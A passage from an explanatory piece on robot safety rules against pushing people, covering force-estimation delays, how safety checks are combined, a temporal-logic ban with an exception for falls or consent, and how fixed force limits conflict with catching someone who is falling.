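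The delay matters more for a rule against pushing, because the system estimates the force at the middle of a one-second window. The estimate arrives about half a second late, when most of a 0.7-second shove is over. The system can detect a contact sooner than it can estimate the force. Chen and colleagues trained it on one contact at a time, but a shove with both hands involves two. They have measured its force errors on a real robot only while the robot was standing. The system also doesn't estimate the area of contact, which is needed to apply the pressure limits, or the other person's movement, which takes cameras to measure.

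### Combining the rules

Robot developers already combine several kinds of safety checks. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes high-level reasoning about safety on top of simpler systems that prevent collisions. For pushing, the command formula could quickly identify possible pushes, and a judge could then decide which to excuse.

The logic for this is simple. Alechina and colleagues write a ban with an exception as a condition that must hold at every moment, so that either the exception applies or the forbidden thing doesn't happen. They also separate runs that never break the ban from runs in which a later act makes up for each violation, such as destroying illegally collected data. If "push" stands for the pattern in the command formula, and "excused" for the judge's decision that the person is falling or has agreed to the contact, the ban is:

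$$\Box\,(\text{push} \rightarrow \text{excused})$$

If a robot must obey both this ban and the force ceiling, the ceiling still prevents it from catching someone at 20 degrees, even if the judge excuses the push. To allow the catch, the people who write the rule would have to set a higher limit for falls. The existing limits are roughly where pressure begins to hurt, and many people would accept some pain, or even a bruise, to avoid hitting the floor. How much force is acceptable depends on how badly the fall might hurt that particular person, which a table with one number for each body part doesn't include.
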